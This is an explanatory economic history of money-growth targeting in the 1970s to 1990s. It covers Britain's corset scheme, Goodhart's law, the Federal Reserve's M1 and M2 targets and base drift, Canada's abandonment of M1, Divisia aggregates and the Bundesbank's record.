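The authorities used the scheme three times: for about 14 months from December 1973, for about nine months from November 1976, and for two years from June 1978. The government ended it in June 1980. The Bank of England's 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, concluded that the scheme had largely contained round-tripping and the growth of large deposits, but had also pushed borrowing into channels that the monetary statistics did not count.

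The main channel was the bank bill. Normally an investor with £1 million might deposit it with a bank, which would lend it to a company. Under the corset, the company could instead sell the investor a bill, which was a promise to repay on a fixed date, guaranteed by the bank. The bill was about as safe and as easy to sell as a large deposit. The company got its loan without the bank taking a deposit, and neither the controlled total nor £M3 included the bill.

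Bills held outside the banks rose from £350 million to £500 million during the first corset. During the second they rose from £320 million to a peak of £430 million, and by early 1978, when the corset was not in force, they had fallen to £150 million. During the third they reached nearly £2.7 billion. From October 1979, when Britain abolished exchange controls, people could also hold sterling deposits with banks abroad, which the corset did not cover.

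The Bank of England could have brought bills under the limit, but it thought this would encourage methods that were harder to measure, such as direct lending between companies. Analysts could at least estimate the quantity of bills from published figures and add it back to £M3. The Bank doubted that any definition of money was free of this problem, because people could develop close substitutes for whatever a direct control restricted.

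Banks also prepared for the corset's return. The limit applied to growth from a starting level, so a bank could gain by building up its deposits beforehand. Between July 1977 and June 1978, while the scheme was off, the deposits it covered grew by 21%, while £M3 grew by 14%. When the authorities brought the corset back in June 1978, they used average deposits from the previous November to April as the base, to deny banks some of this advantage.

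### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Goodhart discussed the experience with Competition and Credit Control in a paper at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, later included in a collection as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). He proposed what he jokingly called Goodhart's law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it to control something. In a first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis behind it.

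He had noticed that countries tended to target whichever aggregate had the most stable past relationship with income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the ones governments had chosen to rely on seemed to have fared worst. Chance could produce some of this pattern, because when officials pick the aggregate with the best record, part of that record is probably luck, and later results will tend to be worse even if nobody reacts to the target. But luck is a poor explanation for errors as large as those in Britain, where M3 was in any case already the official measure and Goodhart had argued against relying on it.

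The British case is also less simple than Goodhart's law suggests. *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73* shows that the Bank and the Treasury had money supply objectives from 1971 but did not publish them, so companies and depositors could not have been reacting to them. They were reacting to new interest rates after the reform, and in part to the special deposits that the Bank was using to restrain credit. The corset was a later, clearer example of pressure on a measured quantity changing what the quantity meant.

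In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas published a more general argument, now known as the Lucas critique. Economists estimate equations from how people behaved under past policies. That behavior depended partly on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy can change the equations economists use to predict its effects.

Goldfeld's equation shows how this could happen. The share γ measures how quickly people adjusted their money holdings in the past. If changes in interest rates had usually been brief, many people would have found it hardly worth adjusting to them. Suppose a central bank then adopts a money growth rule, and people believe it will lower inflation and interest rates for good. They now have reason to adjust much faster, so γ rises. They also want to hold more money, because they lose less interest by holding it, so velocity falls. An official using the old γ would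 underestimate how quickly velocity falls.

Lucas based his conclusion on a theory of how people make decisions, which Goodhart's remark lacked. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart accepts that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, but he considers the law broader because it also covers the authorities' behavior. Once they set a target, they have an incentive to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so.

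### Three causes of drift

These episodes suggest three causes of lasting change in velocity. Innovation can change velocity even without a money target. People can respond to a control by evading it. They may also change their behavior because they expect a policy, sometimes before it starts. The table shows the pattern each cause should leave in the data.

| Cause | Example from the 1970s | When money and spending move apart | After the control ends |
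|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation that would have happened anyway | Better cash management by American companies | Gradually, whether or not there is a control | The change remains |
| Evasion | British bank bills | While the control restricts people | Much of the change reverses |
| Expected policy | Banks building up deposits before a corset | Before the control starts, or when people come to believe in it | The result depends on what people expect next |

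The categories overlap. NOW accounts and overnight repurchase agreements were partly ways around the American ban on interest on checking deposits, although they would have distorted M1 even if the Federal Reserve had not targeted it. Evasion can also turn into lasting innovation, because people who have paid to set up a new market or learned a new technique may keep using it after the control ends.

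Officials at the time saw only a gap between actual money and the forecast, and all three causes could contribute to it. Much of the evidence that separates them came later. For example, the fall in bank bills after the second corset ended showed that many of them had been a response to the control. Officials also had reason to wait, because earlier puzzles in American money demand had tended to disappear when statisticians revised the data.

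The British government announced the corset in December 1973 together with a £1.2 billion cut in planned spending, a month after the Bank of England had raised its lending rate to 13%. Demand for credit then fell as the economy turned down, and the Bank concluded that it was impossible to know what would have happened to money without the corset.

In the United States, Goldfeld could not tell whether the missing money would return, whether it was gone for good but the old equation would still predict changes from the new level, or whether he needed a new equation. He leaned towards the last but had too few observations to estimate one. Each possibility called for a different policy. If companies had permanently learned to manage with less cash, the Federal Reserve needed to supply less M1 for a given level of spending. If they were about to rebuild their balances, that policy would have left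 the economy short of money.

British politicians faced a similar disagreement over Competition and Credit Control. In December 1975 a Conservative Party policy group heard two explanations of the policy's failure, which Needham (2011) quotes in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*. The first, attributed to the Bank of England, was that both the demand for money and its supply were unstable, so the authorities needed ceilings to control the aggregates. The second was that the demand for money had been stable and the Bank had failed to control the supply, largely because politicians had resisted higher interest rates.

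## Money targets in the United States, Britain and Canada, 1975 to 1993

The United States and Canada began publishing targets for money growth in 1975, while economists were still looking for the missing money, and Britain followed in 1976. In *Central Bank Behavior and the Strategy of Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Mishkin (1992) studied these countries and three others. They found that central banks tended to adopt money targets, or take them more seriously, when inflation was their biggest worry. None of the six followed a strict rule. When money and spending diverged, officials redefined the aggregate, adjusted the figures, restarted the target from a new base or switched to another aggregate.

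In March 1975, Congress passed a resolution requiring the Federal Reserve to announce its targets and report on the results. The table shows the targets for M1, the aggregate that received the most attention.

| Year | Target for M1 growth (%) | Actual growth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 5.0–7.5 | 5.3 |
| 1976 | 4.5–7.5 | 5.8 |
| 1977 | 4.5–6.5 | 7.9 |
| 1978 | 4.0–6.5 | 7.2 |
| 1979 | 3.0–6.0 | 5.5 |
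| 1980 | 4.0–6.5 | 7.3 |
| 1981 | 3.5–6.0 | 2.3 |
| 1982 | 2.5–5.5 | 8.5 |
| 1983 | 4.0–8.0 | 10.0 |
| 1984 | 4.0–8.0 | 5.2 |
| 1985 | 4.0–7.0 | 11.9 |
| 1986 | 3.0–8.0 | 15.2 |

M1 growth was within the range in four of the twelve years, above it in seven and below it in one. The figures use the definitions of M1 in force at the time, and the figure for 1981 includes a large adjustment for new types of bank account.

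Before October 1979 the Fed gave its money targets low priority. Its policy committee also set a narrow range for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend reserves to one another overnight, and usually favored that range when it conflicted with the money targets. The Fed had targets for several measures of money, including M2 and M3, so it could usually claim to have met at least one.

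### The change of October 1979

Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979, a year in which consumer prices rose by 13.3%. Kliesen and Wheelock (2020), in *Managing a New Policy Framework*, describe how he persuaded the committee to change course. In September three officials voted against raising the rate at which the Fed lends to banks. Volcker feared that investors would see the split as a sign of weak resolve, and he wanted to do something that would impress them. On October 6 he announced that the Fed would concentrate on controlling the growth of money and let interest rates move much more.

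Banks had to hold reserves in proportion to their deposits. Under the old procedure, if deposits grew faster than planned, the Fed supplied the extra reserves that banks needed to stop the funds rate from rising. Under the new one, Fed staff estimated the reserves that banks would need if money grew on target, and the Fed used this estimate to decide how much to supply by buying bonds. Banks that had expanded too fast then had to borrow from the Fed or bid for other banks' reserves, which pushed up the funds rate. Higher interest rates discouraged borrowing and gave people a reason to hold less money.

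The committee had usually kept the funds rate within a range 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points wide. It now allowed a range of four points, from 11.5% to 15.5%, and later went beyond that range. The rate passed 17% in March 1980, fell below 10% after output declined that spring, and rose to nearly 20% in 1981.

The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman (1988), in *Lessons on Monetary Policy from the 1980s*, found that money growth also became more erratic. M1 shrank at an annual rate of 5.8% in the second quarter of 1980 and grew at 21.1% in the third, largely because of temporary credit controls. Over whole years the Fed came closer to its aim of reducing money growth by about one point a year. In revised figures, M1 grew 8.2% in 1978, 7.9% in 1979, 7.3% in 1980 and 5.1% in 1981. Monetarists complained in the Shadow Open Market Committee's *Policy Statement* (1980) that the Fed had not controlled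 money as it had promised.

Volcker called his view "practical monetarism" and never proposed to keep money growing at a constant rate whatever happened. Bernanke and Mishkin think his main reason for changing the procedure was political. Officials who said they were controlling money could draw attention away from their part in raising interest rates.

Some evidence suggests that the M1 target did affect policy. In *A Price Target for U.S. Monetary Policy?*, Benjamin Friedman and Kuttner (1996) estimated how the funds rate responded to inflation, unemployment and M1's distance from its target. From 1975 to 1986, the funds rate was about half a percentage point higher than inflation and unemployment alone would predict when M1 was 1% above the midpoint of its target range. The result was only marginally significant.

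### Redefining and adjusting M1

The Fed had begun to rely on M1 just as new kinds of account were making it harder to interpret. From late 1978 all commercial banks could offer automatic transfer service (ATS) accounts, which worked much like the interest-paying NOW accounts already available in some states. The old definition of M1 left out ATS accounts, so a customer who moved $1,000 into one from an ordinary checking account reduced M1 by $1,000, even if they still planned to spend the money.

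In early 1980 the Fed replaced M1 with two aggregates. The Congressional Research Service (1982) describes M1-A as mainly currency and ordinary checking deposits at commercial banks, and M1-B as M1-A plus other checkable deposits at all banks and similar institutions. M1 grew by 5.5% in 1979 under the old definition, which put it within the target range, but by 7.9% in later figures under the new definition.

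Transfers from savings accounts still distorted M1 after the Fed redefined it. NOW accounts became legal nationwide on December 31, 1980. When a customer moved $1,000 from a savings account to a NOW account, M1-B rose by $1,000, even if the customer did not intend to spend it. The Fed estimated that such transfers would add 2.5 percentage points to M1-B growth in 1981, so it published "shift-adjusted" figures that excluded them and stated its target on the same basis.

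Broaddus and Goodfriend, in *Base Drift and the Longer Run Growth of M1*, put the actual effect at 2.7 points, slightly more than the width of the target range. Adjusted M1-B grew by about 2.4%, well below the target of 3.5 to 6%. The unadjusted figure was 5.1%, so anyone who compared it with the announced range would have thought that money growth was on target.

The adjustment assumed that people who moved money into NOW accounts still meant to save what came from savings accounts and spend what came from checking accounts. Once both were in the same account, nobody could tell them apart by looking at the balance.

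The Fed's forecasts of these shifts could also be badly wrong. At the start of 1979 it expected transfers to ATS accounts to reduce M1 growth by 3 points, so it set the target range at 1.5 to 4.5%. By mid-year it expected a reduction of only 1.5 points and raised the range to 3 to 6%. Both ranges implied the same growth in the money people meant to spend, 4.5 to 7.5%, but the announced target had risen by half its width.

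In January 1982 the Fed dropped M1-A and the adjusted series and renamed M1-B as M1. M2, a broader aggregate, had shown no slowdown in money growth in 1981. It grew by 9.5% that year, half a point above the top of its range, while adjusted M1 growth fell below its own range.

### The retreat of 1982

By the summer of 1982 the United States was in its worst recession since the 1930s. Unemployment averaged 9.7% that year, banks were failing at a record postwar rate, and in August Mexico had trouble paying its foreign debts. Yet M1 was above its target range, so the Fed's procedure called for higher interest rates.

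The Fed instead let short-term interest rates fall by almost three points in August. In October Volcker acknowledged that the M1 target was no longer in effect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Latest weekly money data* (1982) put M1 at $473.1 billion on November 22, $12.4 billion above the top of the range. Later revisions showed M1 growing at an annual rate of 4.6% in the first half of 1982, which was inside the range, but the figures officials had at the time showed growth consistently above it.

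The committee now targeted the amount that banks borrowed from the Fed. Banks borrow more when the federal funds rate is high compared with the rate the Fed charges them, so holding their borrowing steady has much the same effect as holding the funds rate steady. Month-to-month changes in short-term interest rates soon became even smaller than before 1979.

Inflation had fallen sharply in the meantime, but the targets may have contributed less to this than the timing suggests. Broaddus and Goodfriend point out that the Fed had announced a gradual reduction in money growth, but in 1981 adjusted M1 grew 4.6 percentage points more slowly than it had on average over the previous five years. They attribute the fall in inflation to this unexpected shortfall, which may also have worsened the recession.

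The results of the 1980s do not support the hope that announcing money targets would reduce inflation with less economic harm. Supporters had thought that employers and workers would expect lower inflation and agree to smaller wage increases. Benjamin Friedman measured the harm in point-years, each equal to one year with unemployment one percentage point above its normal level. Bringing inflation down from nearly 10% to about 3% took about 14 point-years, or two for each point of inflation. That was at the low end of earlier estimates, which had assumed no benefit from announced targets, but a rise in the dollar had also helped by making imports cheaper. The public may nevertheless have believed the announcements. Ferderer (1994) compared the targets with surveys of expected money growth and found that the targets were credible between 1978 and 1993, though less so after 1985.

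### Base drift

The Fed also measured each new target from wherever M1 had ended up, a practice known as base drift. In an example from Broaddus and Goodfriend, the Fed aims for M1 to reach $500 billion by the end of the year, but it reaches $520 billion. If the next year's target is 6% growth, M1 can rise to $551 billion when growth is measured from $520 billion, but only to $530 billion when it is measured from the original goal of $500 billion. With base drift, the Fed can therefore hit its second-year target without removing any of the first year's excess.

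Between 1975 and 1978 the Fed started a new one-year target every quarter, so it gave up correcting most misses within three months. After 1978 it usually started a new target once a year. Broaddus and Goodfriend calculated where M1 would have been if the Fed had set the same growth targets but hit the midpoint every time, with each year starting from the previous year's goal. By the end of 1984 M1 would have been $477.2 billion, while the comparable actual figure was $534.5 billion. Base drift accounted for the $57.3 billion difference, which was about a quarter of all the growth in M1 since 1975.

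The base could also drift downwards. In their adjusted series, M1 was $414.1 billion at the end of 1980. Growth of 4.75%, the midpoint of the 1981 range, would have taken it to $433.8 billion, but it reached only $424.1 billion, and the Fed used this lower figure as the base for 1982. Growth of 4%, the midpoint for 1982, would have taken M1 to $441.1 billion from the actual base or $451.1 billion from the intended one. M1 ended 1982 at $462.3 billion, an overshoot of $21.2 billion by the Fed's method, but only $11.2 billion if the Fed had been trying to make up for the 1981 shortfall.

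Base drift is the right response to a permanent change in the demand for money, but after a temporary increase in demand it leaves a surplus of money that raises prices. In 1982 the Fed thought velocity might have fallen permanently, which was a reason to accept the higher level of M1 as the base for 1983. It rebased again in mid-1983 after another overshoot.

Broaddus and Goodfriend accepted that the Fed should move the target path when it had conclusive evidence of a permanent change in the demand for money. They objected to automatic rebasing because each new target hid the previous miss from the public, which gave officials less reason to prevent the next one. Bernanke and Mishkin add that the central bank would have to identify the change and explain it to the public. Inflation rose in the late 1970s, so the Fed was probably not just accommodating changes in the demand for money at that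 time.

### Faster money growth and lower inflation

M1 velocity had risen by about 3% a year for most of the postwar period, and most economists expected this to continue, but it fell. Benjamin Friedman's figures for the ratio of M1 to gross national product (GNP), a measure of total spending, imply that velocity dropped from 6.82 at the end of 1980 to 5.93 in the spring of 1987. M1 grew by an average of 10.8% a year between the middle of 1982 and the middle of 1987, its fastest sustained growth since the Second World War. Yet inflation, measured by the price index for the whole economy, fell from 9.7% in 1981 to 2.6% in 1986.

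Milton Friedman had expected the opposite. In a 1984 paper he compared money growth over two-year periods with inflation over the next two years. The first five rows of the table are his data, slightly revised, and Benjamin Friedman later added the last two results.

| Two years from the third quarter of | M1 growth (% a year) | Inflation in the next two years (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 6.9 | 9.5 |
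| 1973 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 1975 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| 1977 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| 1979 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| 1981 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1983 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

In the first five rows, faster money growth generally comes before higher inflation, with a correlation of 0.70. Money growth then rose from 6.1% to 9.2%. Milton Friedman thought inflation moved one for one with money growth after two years, so this rise would have taken inflation from 4.8% to about 8%. He predicted that inflation would be "decidedly higher" in 1983 to 1985 than in the previous two years, and told *Fortune* that it might reach 9% by the end of 1984. Inflation instead fell to 3.3%. Across all seven rows, the correlation is −0.23.

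More elaborate methods also failed. When economists forecast money demand with equations like Goldfeld's, their typical errors were 0.5 to 1.5% before 1974 and 4 to 8% after 1982. Equations that predict spending from money and government expenditure, like the St. Louis equation, explained 32% of the variation in spending growth between 1960 and 1979, but only 2% in data from 1970 to 1986.

Benjamin Friedman had earlier proposed that the Fed watch total borrowing as well as money, to guard against misleading signals from either. Borrowing had been a nearly constant share of national income for decades, but that share rose steeply after 1982. Anyone who used borrowing to check the monetary figures would have become more confident in a mistaken forecast of high inflation.

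When M1 rose far above its range in 1985, the Fed had to decide what to do without knowing how things would turn out. It could bring M1 back into range and risk ending the recovery, or ignore M1 and risk higher inflation. It chose to ignore M1, as Stern recounts in *The Fed's Money Supply Ranges* (1986). Part of the increase may have been deliberate, since Bernanke and Mishkin think the Fed was also letting money grow faster to bring down the dollar.

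### What a fixed rule would have done

Suppose that at the end of 1980 Congress had imposed a fixed growth rule for M1. For stable prices, with 3% real growth and 3% velocity growth, Milton Friedman's formula gives

0% + 3% − 3% = 0%

A less ambitious Congress might have accepted 3% inflation and set money growth at 3%. The table shows the total change in spending over the following six and a half years, first if velocity had risen as expected and then with its actual fall.

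| Fixed annual growth of M1 | Change in spending expected by mid-1987 | Change in spending with actual velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +21% | −13% |
| 3% | +47% | +5% |

In both cases spending ends up 28% below the plan. Actual M1 grew by about 9% a year over this period, and spending rose by roughly 55%. Under the 3% rule, prices would have had to fall by at least a tenth for output to grow as much as it actually did. Wages and debts adjust slowly, so a long depression would have been more likely.

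Benjamin Friedman puts the shortfall at more than 40%, but his projection from the earlier trend implies that velocity should have risen by nearly 6% a year after 1980. The lower estimate of the shortfall assumes that the familiar 3% growth would continue.

Even 28% is probably too high, because the table assumes that velocity would have fallen as much under a fixed rule. People held more M1 partly because inflation and interest rates had come down. If the Fed had not supplied the extra money, interest rates would have been higher for a time, and people would have held less M1. In the numerical example of Poole's model, an increase in money demand lowers spending by half as much. If the same proportion applied here, spending would have been about 15% below the plan.

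In a related objection, Broaddus and Goodfriend argue that the abrupt slowdown in money growth in 1981 might have caused some of the fall in velocity. If M1 growth had slowed as gradually as the Fed had announced, inflation would probably have fallen more gradually too, and velocity might have been easier to predict. But their account does not explain why velocity was still so far below its old trend in 1987.

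### Britain's Medium-Term Financial Strategy

Margaret Thatcher's government introduced its Medium-Term Financial Strategy in March 1980, when inflation was approaching 20%. The government promised to reduce the growth of £M3 in steps over several years. To make the promise credible, it also planned to borrow less, so that it would be less tempted to finance itself by creating money.

| Period | Target for £M3 growth (%) | Actual growth (%) |
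|---|---|---|
| June 1979 – October 1980 | 7–11 | 17.2 |
| February 1980 – April 1981 | 7–11 | 19.4 |
| February 1981 – April 1982 | 6–10 | 12.8 |
| February 1982 – April 1983 | 8–12 | 11.2 |
| February 1983 – April 1984 | 7–11 | 9.5 |
| February 1984 – April 1985 | 6–10 | 11.9 |
| March 1985 – March 1986 | 5–9 | 16.7 |
| March 1986 – March 1987 | 11–15 | 19.0 |

The first target under the strategy was 7 to 11%, but £M3 grew by 19.4%. The government had ended the corset in June 1980, a few months into the target period. Banks could again compete freely for large deposits, and did so aggressively. Companies that had borrowed by issuing bank bills could return to ordinary loans, and investors who had held the bills could return to deposits. This added to £M3 even where the amount that companies borrowed stayed the same. Some of the overshoot in 1980 was therefore a correction of earlier figures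 that had been too low.

The strong pound, rising unemployment and slow growth of the narrower aggregates all suggested that policy was very tight. Judged by £M3, it was far too loose. The government could have hit its £M3 target only by making a severe recession worse.

In 1982 officials responded to the earlier overshoots by raising the range for £M3 and adding targets for M1 and PSL2, which was a broader aggregate than £M3. From 1984 they also set a target for M0, which is mostly notes and coins. £M3 growth was again far above target in 1985 and 1986. The end of the corset does not explain this, because it could raise £M3 only once. Officials by that time blamed financial innovation for disrupting the relation between broad money and income. They suspended the £M3 target in October 1985, set a much higher one in 1986, suspended that too and dropped it in 1987.

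M0 usually grew at close to its target rate, but this did not keep inflation low. In 1987 and 1988 the authorities informally capped the pound at three German marks. M0 growth then exceeded its target range, and inflation rose sharply. Bernanke and Mishkin count this in M0's favor, because its rapid growth was an early sign of the inflation. In October 1990 the authorities nevertheless chose a different anchor for monetary policy by joining the European system of fixed exchange rates.

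### Canada's withdrawal in 1982

The Bank of Canada came much closer to its targets. In November 1975, when the government was also imposing wage and price controls, it had announced that it would gradually reduce M1 growth.

| Target announced | Target for M1 growth (%) | Growth until the next target (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| November 1975 | 10–15 | 9.3 |
| August 1976 | 8–12 | 7.7 |
| October 1977 | 7–11 | 9.3 |
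| September 1978 | 6–10 | 5.1 |
| December 1979 | 5–9 | 5.9 |
| February 1981 | 4–8 | 0.4 |

M1 growth never exceeded its target range, so a failure to restrain M1 cannot explain why inflation rose again in the late 1970s and especially in 1980. Charles Freedman, then a deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, gives two reasons for the rise in *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy in the Twenty-First Century*.

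One was financial innovation. Like American banks, Canadian banks helped businesses invest spare balances overnight, and they offered households accounts that combined checking and saving. Both took money out of M1. In the early 1980s the demand for M1 fell by about 15%, so each remaining dollar supported about 18% more spending. If the Bank had pushed M1 back up to its target, it would have added money that people no longer needed for payments.

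The other was that Canadians' demand for M1 responded strongly to interest rates, so the Bank could stay on target while inflation built up. Suppose that rising prices push M1 2% above its target, and that people hold 2% less M1 for each one-point rise in interest rates. A one-point rise would then bring M1 back to target. But if inflation has meanwhile risen by two points, the cost of borrowing after inflation has fallen by a point, and people have more reason to borrow and spend.

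Canada had also largely avoided base drift. The Bank of Canada usually set a new target about every thirteen months, when M1 was near the middle of its range, so little past error carried into the new target. Its targets were therefore more consistent than the Fed's, but no better protected against a change in velocity.

Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, had warned in 1975 that M1 would be useful only while people's holdings of money for each dollar of income followed a predictable pattern. On November 29, 1982, in *Recovering from Inflation* (Bouey, 1982), he announced that the Bank no longer had a target for M1. He later said, "We did not abandon M1, M1 abandoned us." In a statement to a Senate committee the week after the announcement, Bouey (1982) explained that the Bank had already ignored M1 for more than a year. It had delayed the announcement because it hoped to adjust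 the target for shifts in people's money holdings, as it had done before, but the shifts were too large and were still going on.

The Bank then looked for another aggregate to replace M1. Stephen Poloz, who later became governor, joined in 1981 hoping to save the money targets. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, he recalls, "I just proved that they were unreliable." Canada adopted inflation targets in 1991.

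Many economists at the time blamed deregulation for the instability of money demand. That explanation fits the United States, where Congress had legalized NOW accounts nationwide, and Britain, where the government had ended the corset. But Canada had removed its controls on interest rates more than a decade before the instability began. Its experience shows that innovation by banks could undermine a target without any change in the law.

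### From M2 to Greenspan's testimony

The Fed set no target for M1 in 1987 and gave more weight to M2. Transfers between savings and checking accounts did not distort M2, which had also grown within its range every year from 1983 to 1986.

In the late 1980s the Fed's economists used M2 in a model called P-star, which estimated the price level that the existing quantity of money would eventually support:

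P* = (M2 × V*) / Y*

V* is the long-run average velocity of M2, and Y* is the output the economy can sustain. Suppose M2 is $3,200 billion, V* is 1.6 and Y* is $5,000 billion. P* is then 3,200 × 1.6 / 5,000, or 1.024. If the price index is now 1.00, prices should rise by about 2.4% in total before they settle. If M2 were only $3,000 billion, P* would be 0.96, and the model would predict a 4% fall in prices. Velocity can vary from year to year in the model, but it must eventually return to the same average.

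M2 growth then slowed unexpectedly, from 5.2% in 1988 to 2.7% in 1991, near the bottom of a range that the Fed had lowered. Alan Greenspan (1993), Volcker's successor, told a House subcommittee in July 1993 that by past relationships M2 would have indicated an economy in severe contraction. The economy was in fact growing moderately, with inflation at about 3%.

Greenspan attributed much of M2's weakness to changes in banking. Many savings institutions had shrunk, and commercial banks were lending less after heavy losses on earlier loans. With fewer loans to finance, they had little reason to offer attractive interest rates on deposits. Savers moved money into bond and stock mutual funds, which paid more and were not part of M2. Their spending did not fall with M2, so M2's velocity rose.

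The Fed therefore cut its target range for M2 in 1993 from 2–6% to 1–5%. Greenspan called this "purely a technical matter" and said policy was no tighter. With velocity rising faster, the same growth in spending required less money.

M2 velocity was now rising, so a fixed M2 rule that ignored the change would have made policy too loose. In the 1980s, a fixed M1 rule would have made policy too tight, because M1 velocity had fallen below its trend.

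Greenspan told Congress that the Fed had "downgraded" M2 as a reliable indicator, and that the long-run relationship behind P-star also seemed to have broken down. He thought both might recover once banks had rebuilt their finances and savers had adjusted to the new investments. In the meantime the Fed would look at a wide range of data, especially real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation). It would have to judge whether those rates were above or below the level that would keep the economy at its potential, and Greenspan admitted that nobody could estimate that level with much confidence.

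The law still required the Fed to report on money growth. Benjamin Friedman and Kuttner noted in 1996 that the Fed continued to give Congress ranges for M2 and M3, but avoided calling them targets and did not say how they related to its policy.

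## Disputes over what failed, 1975 to 2026

The Federal Reserve stopped announcing ranges for money growth in 2000. In an interview published in 2001, Milton Friedman showed a chart of M2 velocity, which had been steady for three decades and then jumped in the early 1990s. His comment was "I'm baffled," as Ireland (2022) recounts in *What Would Milton Friedman Say about the Recent Surge in Money Growth?* In 2003 he told the *Financial Times*, "The use of quantity of money as a target has not been a success." The Mises Institute's *Friedman changes his mind* also quotes his next sentence, in which he doubted that he would still "push it as hard as I once did."

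Friedman still accepted the theory behind the targets. Two months later, in *The Fed's Thermostat* (The Wall Street Journal, 2003), he used the equation of exchange to explain the Fed's task, which he thought it had performed well since about 1985. Other economists have gone further in defending money targets, or at least the theory. They argue that central banks never followed the rule, that they measured money badly, that Germany and Switzerland succeeded with targets, and that money still helps to explain inflation.

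### A rule that nobody followed

The economist Scott Sumner (2016), in *Was the so-called "monetarist experiment" ever tried?*, accepts that the Fed used M1 as a guide from 1979 to 1982 and that tight money brought inflation down. But Friedman had proposed a constant growth rate, and money growth became less stable then. In a 1983 lecture quoted by Ireland, Friedman complained that the Fed had kept targeting the federal funds rate and had changed it too slowly, so money grew too fast on average and occasionally slowed too sharply, causing a recession.

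This is a good reason not to treat the Volcker years as a test of the k-percent rule, but it does not show that the rule would have worked. The rule could have worked only if velocity had been more stable under steady money growth than it was under the Fed's erratic policy, as Friedman expected. According to the Mercatus Center's *What Would Milton Friedman Say about Market Monetarism?*, he had observed that velocity tended to fall in depressions and rise in inflationary booms, and he blamed most of this on unstable monetary policy.

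Germany's experience gives him some support. The Bundesbank, the German central bank, thought that money and spending had stayed more closely related in Germany than elsewhere. *German Monetary Targeting* (1997), a review published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports the Bundesbank's explanation that Germany had deregulated its financial markets early, and that inflation and regulation had given financial firms little reason to invent new products.

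Canada's experience is evidence for the opposite view, since the demand for M1 fell there even though M1 growth never exceeded its target range. In the United States, M2 velocity jumped in the 1990s, when inflation was only about 3%. Ireland cites research by the economist John Duca that traces the jump to innovations that made stock and bond funds easier to turn into cash. Steady money growth would not have prevented those innovations.

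Ireland also traces American M2 velocity back to 1867. It fell persistently until the end of the Second World War and has mostly fallen since the mid-1990s, so the level velocity of 1960 to 1990 was the exception. Friedman had allowed for a trend in velocity, but setting a fixed rule requires knowing the trend in advance, and the trend has changed more than once since 1867.

Sumner, who makes the "never tried" argument, does not want anyone to try the rule, which he calls "probably a lousy idea."

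### Weighting money by how useful it is for payments

M2 counts a dollar in a savings account the same as a dollar in a checking account, while M1, as the Fed defined it when it set money targets, excluded savings accounts. In 1980 the economist William Barnett proposed a compromise, now known as a Divisia aggregate, that weights each asset according to the payment services it provides.

Nobody can observe these services directly, so Barnett inferred their value from the interest that people give up. Someone who keeps money in an account that pays less than a safe investment must think the convenience is worth the difference. If R is the interest rate on an investment that is no use for payments, r is the rate on an asset and m is the amount of it that people hold, the asset's weight is

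weight = (R − r) × m / (sum of (R − r) × m for all the assets)

The growth of the Divisia aggregate is the weighted average of the growth rates of its assets.

Suppose people hold $500 billion in checking accounts, which pay nothing, and $500 billion in savings accounts, which pay 8%. The investment pays 10%. People give up $50 billion a year in interest on their checking accounts and $10 billion on their savings accounts. Checking accounts therefore get a weight of 50/60, or 83%, and savings accounts get 17%.

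| Event | Checking accounts only | Simple sum | Divisia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings accounts grow by 12% | 0% | +6% | +2% |
| Customers move $50 billion from checking to savings | −10% | 0% | −7% |

Weights of this kind would have helped with the American figures for 1981, when customers moved savings into the new NOW accounts. M1, as defined at the time, rose by the full amount moved. A Divisia aggregate that included both the old and new accounts would not have changed if they paid the same interest.

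Two papers published in 1992 helped persuade economists that interest rates were a better guide to the economy than money. Michael Belongia, and later Belongia and Ireland, ran similar statistical tests with Divisia aggregates in place of the official ones. Ireland reports that much of money's power to predict the economy returned. Some of the apparent breakdown in the link between money and spending therefore probably came from mismeasuring money.

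But a Divisia aggregate is sensitive to the choice of R. If the investment in the example pays 9% instead of 10%, the weight on savings accounts falls from 17% to 10%. Someone must also choose which assets to include, and a Divisia version of M2 would still have missed the savings that moved into bond funds in the 1990s. The tests were also about prediction, which is easier than control. Banks set many of the interest rates that determine the weights, so a central bank that targeted a Divisia aggregate could again change the behavior that made the aggregate useful.

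The Bundesbank had trouble with a cruder weighted aggregate. Until 1987 its target was the central bank money stock, which counted currency in full, checking deposits at 16.6%, time deposits at 12.4% and savings deposits at 8.1%. These weights were the reserve requirements of January 1974 rather than measures of usefulness for payments, so the episode does not test Barnett's method. In 1986 and 1987 low interest rates and a strong currency led people to hold more cash. The central bank money stock grew about 8% each year, while M3, an unweighted total, grew 7% and then 6%. The Bundesbank switched its target to M3 in 1988.

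### The Bundesbank's 24 targets

Germany's record is the strongest evidence for money targets. Between 1974 and 1982 its inflation averaged 4.8% a year, compared with 9% in the United States. In *Opting Out of the Great Inflation* (2013), Beyer, Gaspar and colleagues give much of the credit to the annual targets that the Bundesbank set from 1975 to 1998. Otmar Issing, who co-wrote the paper, had been the bank's chief economist.

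The Bundesbank calculated each target much as Friedman had calculated his 4%. For 1994 it allowed 2% for inflation and 2.5% for growth in the economy's capacity, and added 1% because velocity tended to fall by that much each year. The total was 5.5%, and it announced a range of 4 to 6%. Unlike Friedman, the bank recalculated the figure every year. It often missed its targets.

| Period | Targets | Missed | Average inflation (%) |
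|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1978 | 4 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 1979–1985 | 7 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 1986–1988 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 1989–1991 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1992–1998 | 7 | 4 | 2.3 |
| All years | 24 | 11 | 3.0 |

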